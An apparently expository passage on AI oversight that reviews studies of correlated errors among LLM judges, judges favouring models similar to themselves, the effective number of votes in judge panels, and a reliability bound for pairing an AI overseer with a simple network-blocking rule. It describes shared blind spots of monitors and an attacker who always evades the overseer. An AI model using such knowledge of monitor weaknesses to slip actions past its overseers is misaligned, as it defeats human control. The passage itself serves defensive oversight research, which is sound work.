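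These figures show which wrong answers the models choose, not whether they are wrong on the same questions. When the verdict is accept or reject, two wrong verdicts are always the same, so the measure cannot reveal a blind spot. In a second experiment, which is closer to oversight, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

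Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracies would produce by chance. Nine judges graded the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

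Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. They warn that errors could become more correlated just as people find them harder to spot and rely more on AI overseers. Their evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Three papers from 2026 measured panels of judges and reported an "effective number" of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

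| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.51 |

With a correlation of 0.36, the effective number of votes stays below 2.8 however many judges of the same kind join the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than adding one with another prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. The two results are compatible, because a correlation of 0.34 still limits a panel to about three effective votes.

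The effective number is an average, so it does not show whether every judge fails on the same inputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives more direct evidence. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and all nine were right on 290. Combining the 51 items with any 51 of the 290 gives a hard-core set for these nine judges, because each judge is right on exactly half of it. The set contains about a tenth of all items.

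A better prompt might still do well on these items. In about half of the mistakes on them, the judges reported a contradiction where the reference label indicated none. A prompt that warns against this error is an obvious candidate for step 4.

### A second check that might be perfect

Since a second AI overseer is likely to share some of the first one's errors, it may be better to add a different kind of check. Littlewood and Rushby analyse systems with one complex part that sometimes fails and another so simple that it may have no faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a program of about 100,000 lines and a simple hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor.

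Let p_A be the probability that the complex part fails on a randomly chosen occasion, and p_B the probability that the simple part contains any fault. In the worst case, a faulty simple part fails whenever the complex part does, so the probability that both fail, given p_A and p_B, is at most p_A·p_B. This bound requires only that the presence of a fault in the simple part be independent of whether the complex part fails on a given occasion. The failures of the two parts need not be independent.

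Applying this to AI oversight is again an inference. If an overseer misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and a simple rule blocking all network access has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, a harmful network action gets past both with probability at most one in 100,000. If an attacker can always get past the overseer, p_A is 1 and the bound is 1 per cent. The method works only for dangers that a simple rule can cover, and no such rule can decide whether an argument is misleading.
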